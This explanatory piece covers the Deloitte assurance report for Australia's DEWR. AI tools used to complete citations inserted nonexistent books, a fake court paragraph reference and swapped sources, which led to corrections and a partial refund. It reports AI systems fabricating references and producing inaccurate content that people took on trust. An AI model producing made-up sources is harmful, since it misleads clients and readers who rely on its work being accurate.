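Three days before delivery, DEWR staff sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes and called them formatting issues. They didn't notice that some of the cited works were invented. In August, a journalist passed on an academic's complaint that the report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. One appeared in at least six footnotes, with exact page numbers but no links, so checking links couldn't have exposed it. The report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of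 a court order that had no such paragraphs.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool at the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff then reviewed the output and caught some but not all of the errors. If this account is right, the errors entered after the research was finished, and a reviewer who checked only an earlier draft would have missed them.

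Formatting doesn't explain everything, though. Deloitte replaced one nonexistent article, supposedly about the social security system, with a real one by the same author about the office of the information commissioner. It is hard to see how formatting could turn one into the other, or why both would support the same sentence.

Deloitte first said that the errors were limited to footnotes and references. In September, it also corrected the court case summary in the main text and disclosed that it had used AI, with DEWR's agreement, to help analyse the system's code. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) called this revision "a small number of corrections", but DEWR published another corrected version in February 2026.

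DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded it, which was about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the recommendations still stood, but a critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust them because AI had done the core analysis. The invented references don't prove that the analysis of the code was wrong. But if Deloitte could replace a source with one on a different subject without changing any recommendation, the recommendations probably never depended on that source.
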